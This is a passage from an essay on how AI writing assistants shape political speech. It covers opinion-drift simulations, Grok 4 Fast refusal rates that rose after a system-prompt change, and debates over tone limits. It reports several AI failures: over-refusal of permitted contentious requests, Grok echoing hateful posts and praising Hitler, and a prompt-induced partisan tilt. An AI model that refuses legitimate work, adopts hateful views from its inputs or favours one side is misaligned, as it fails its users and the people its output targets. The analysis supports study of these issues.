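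where λ is the weight people give to their original opinion and 1 − m is how strongly the AI pulls each post towards its own neutral point. With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8, the multiplier is 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.6. An editor that moved opinions by 0.04 at first would eventually move the average by about 0.06. In simulations on a real Twitter network where 60 percent of users adopted the AI, the change in opinion on abortion reached 8.9 times the initial shift. These figures come from a model of how opinions spread, so they show what could happen, not what has happened on any platform.

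The study tested polishing, not the removal of insults, and it excluded the few texts that models refused to edit because of offensive content. An assistant told to change only "parasites" might leave the stance intact, or it might soften the whole post. To find out, researchers could have models remove the same insult from posts on both sides of the rent control debate, then ask supporters and opponents whether the edited posts still made their case. Until someone does that, an assistant should change as few words as possible and show the user what it changed.

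### A quick remedy for refusals

Developers can reduce refusals without retraining a model. When xAI released Grok 4 Fast, it scored about 78 percent on SpeechMap, although the company's models usually scored above 90. SpeechMap published the result, and someone from xAI later asked for a retest after the company had changed the system prompt to reduce refusals.

| Version of Grok 4 Fast | Complete answers before | Complete answers after |
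|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 77.5% | 94.1% |
| Non-reasoning | 77.9% | 97.9% |

The share of requests that did not get a complete answer fell by about three-quarters for the reasoning version and nine-tenths for the other version. Much of the earlier caution was therefore easy to remove, and anyone who wanted help with a contentious view benefited.

The score can't show what else changed, because a civil argument and an abusive one can both count as complete. A new system prompt might make a model more likely to argue for unpopular views, more likely to insult people, or both. To separate these effects, xAI would have to compare the model's responses to civil and insulting requests from both sides before and after the change.

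An instruction about tone can also affect content. In July 2025, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI blamed instructions that told Grok to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. Some of those posts were hateful, and Grok copied their views as well as their tone. xAI removed the instructions.

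A system prompt can also make a model favor one side without causing refusals. Tsirtsis and colleagues used X's published instructions to have Grok 4.1 Fast explain 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok's comments supported the post's position more often when the post opposed abortion rights, by an estimated 24 percentage points. When the researchers removed the line about "based insights" and mainstream narratives, the gap was no longer statistically significant. SpeechMap would not detect a difference like this because Grok completed every task.

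An assistant can refuse fewer requests and still keep some limits. In the Oversight Board's later test, Grok 4 Fast still refused most requests involving violence, though not equally for all governments. A developer who loosens a system prompt should check that the remaining limits apply equally.

### Who should choose the tone?

A strong argument for letting users choose the tone is that an assistant with no rule against insults can't enforce one unevenly. It also respects people who regard anger or ridicule as part of their message. Refusing to write an insult such as "parasites" achieves little if the user can easily add it.

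OpenAI's October 2026 Spec lets style follow the user's preferences. ChatGPT users can already choose a base style and tone and adjust its warmth, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Those settings control how ChatGPT talks to the user and needn't apply to what it writes about other people, since a user who likes blunt answers may still want a courteous letter to the council.

The case for firm limits is that people outside the conversation need protection. The tenant can choose to read an insult, but the landlord has no say in whether the tenant publishes it. An assistant also makes abuse easier to produce. Someone who would tire after writing three insulting posts could ask for three hundred, each worded differently, and send them all to the same letting agent.

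Companies may also have self-interested reasons for limits. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. That goal is a risky basis for a tone rule, because an insult to a popular or powerful group may cause more bad publicity than the same insult to anyone else. A developer that refused whatever might embarrass it would protect some targets more than others.

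Many users will also encounter these models in other companies' products. Anthropic says that developers who build on Claude needn't follow Anthropic's standards for even-handedness and can configure Claude to reflect their own values, as long as they comply with Anthropic's usage policy. A tenants' union could offer an assistant that argues only for rent control. If it refused to write for landlords, users could mistake the union's choice for Claude's own rule.

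A reasonable compromise is to let users choose any tone, including scorn, for arguments about policies and public figures, and to keep fixed limits on threats, incitement and abuse aimed at private individuals. Under that rule, the assistant would write a post calling the city's rent policy idiotic for either the tenant or the landlord, but it wouldn't write either of them three hundred messages calling a named neighbour a parasite. "Landlords are parasites" insults a group rather than a particular person, so a company could reasonably allow or refuse it, provided it treated "tenants are parasites" the same way.
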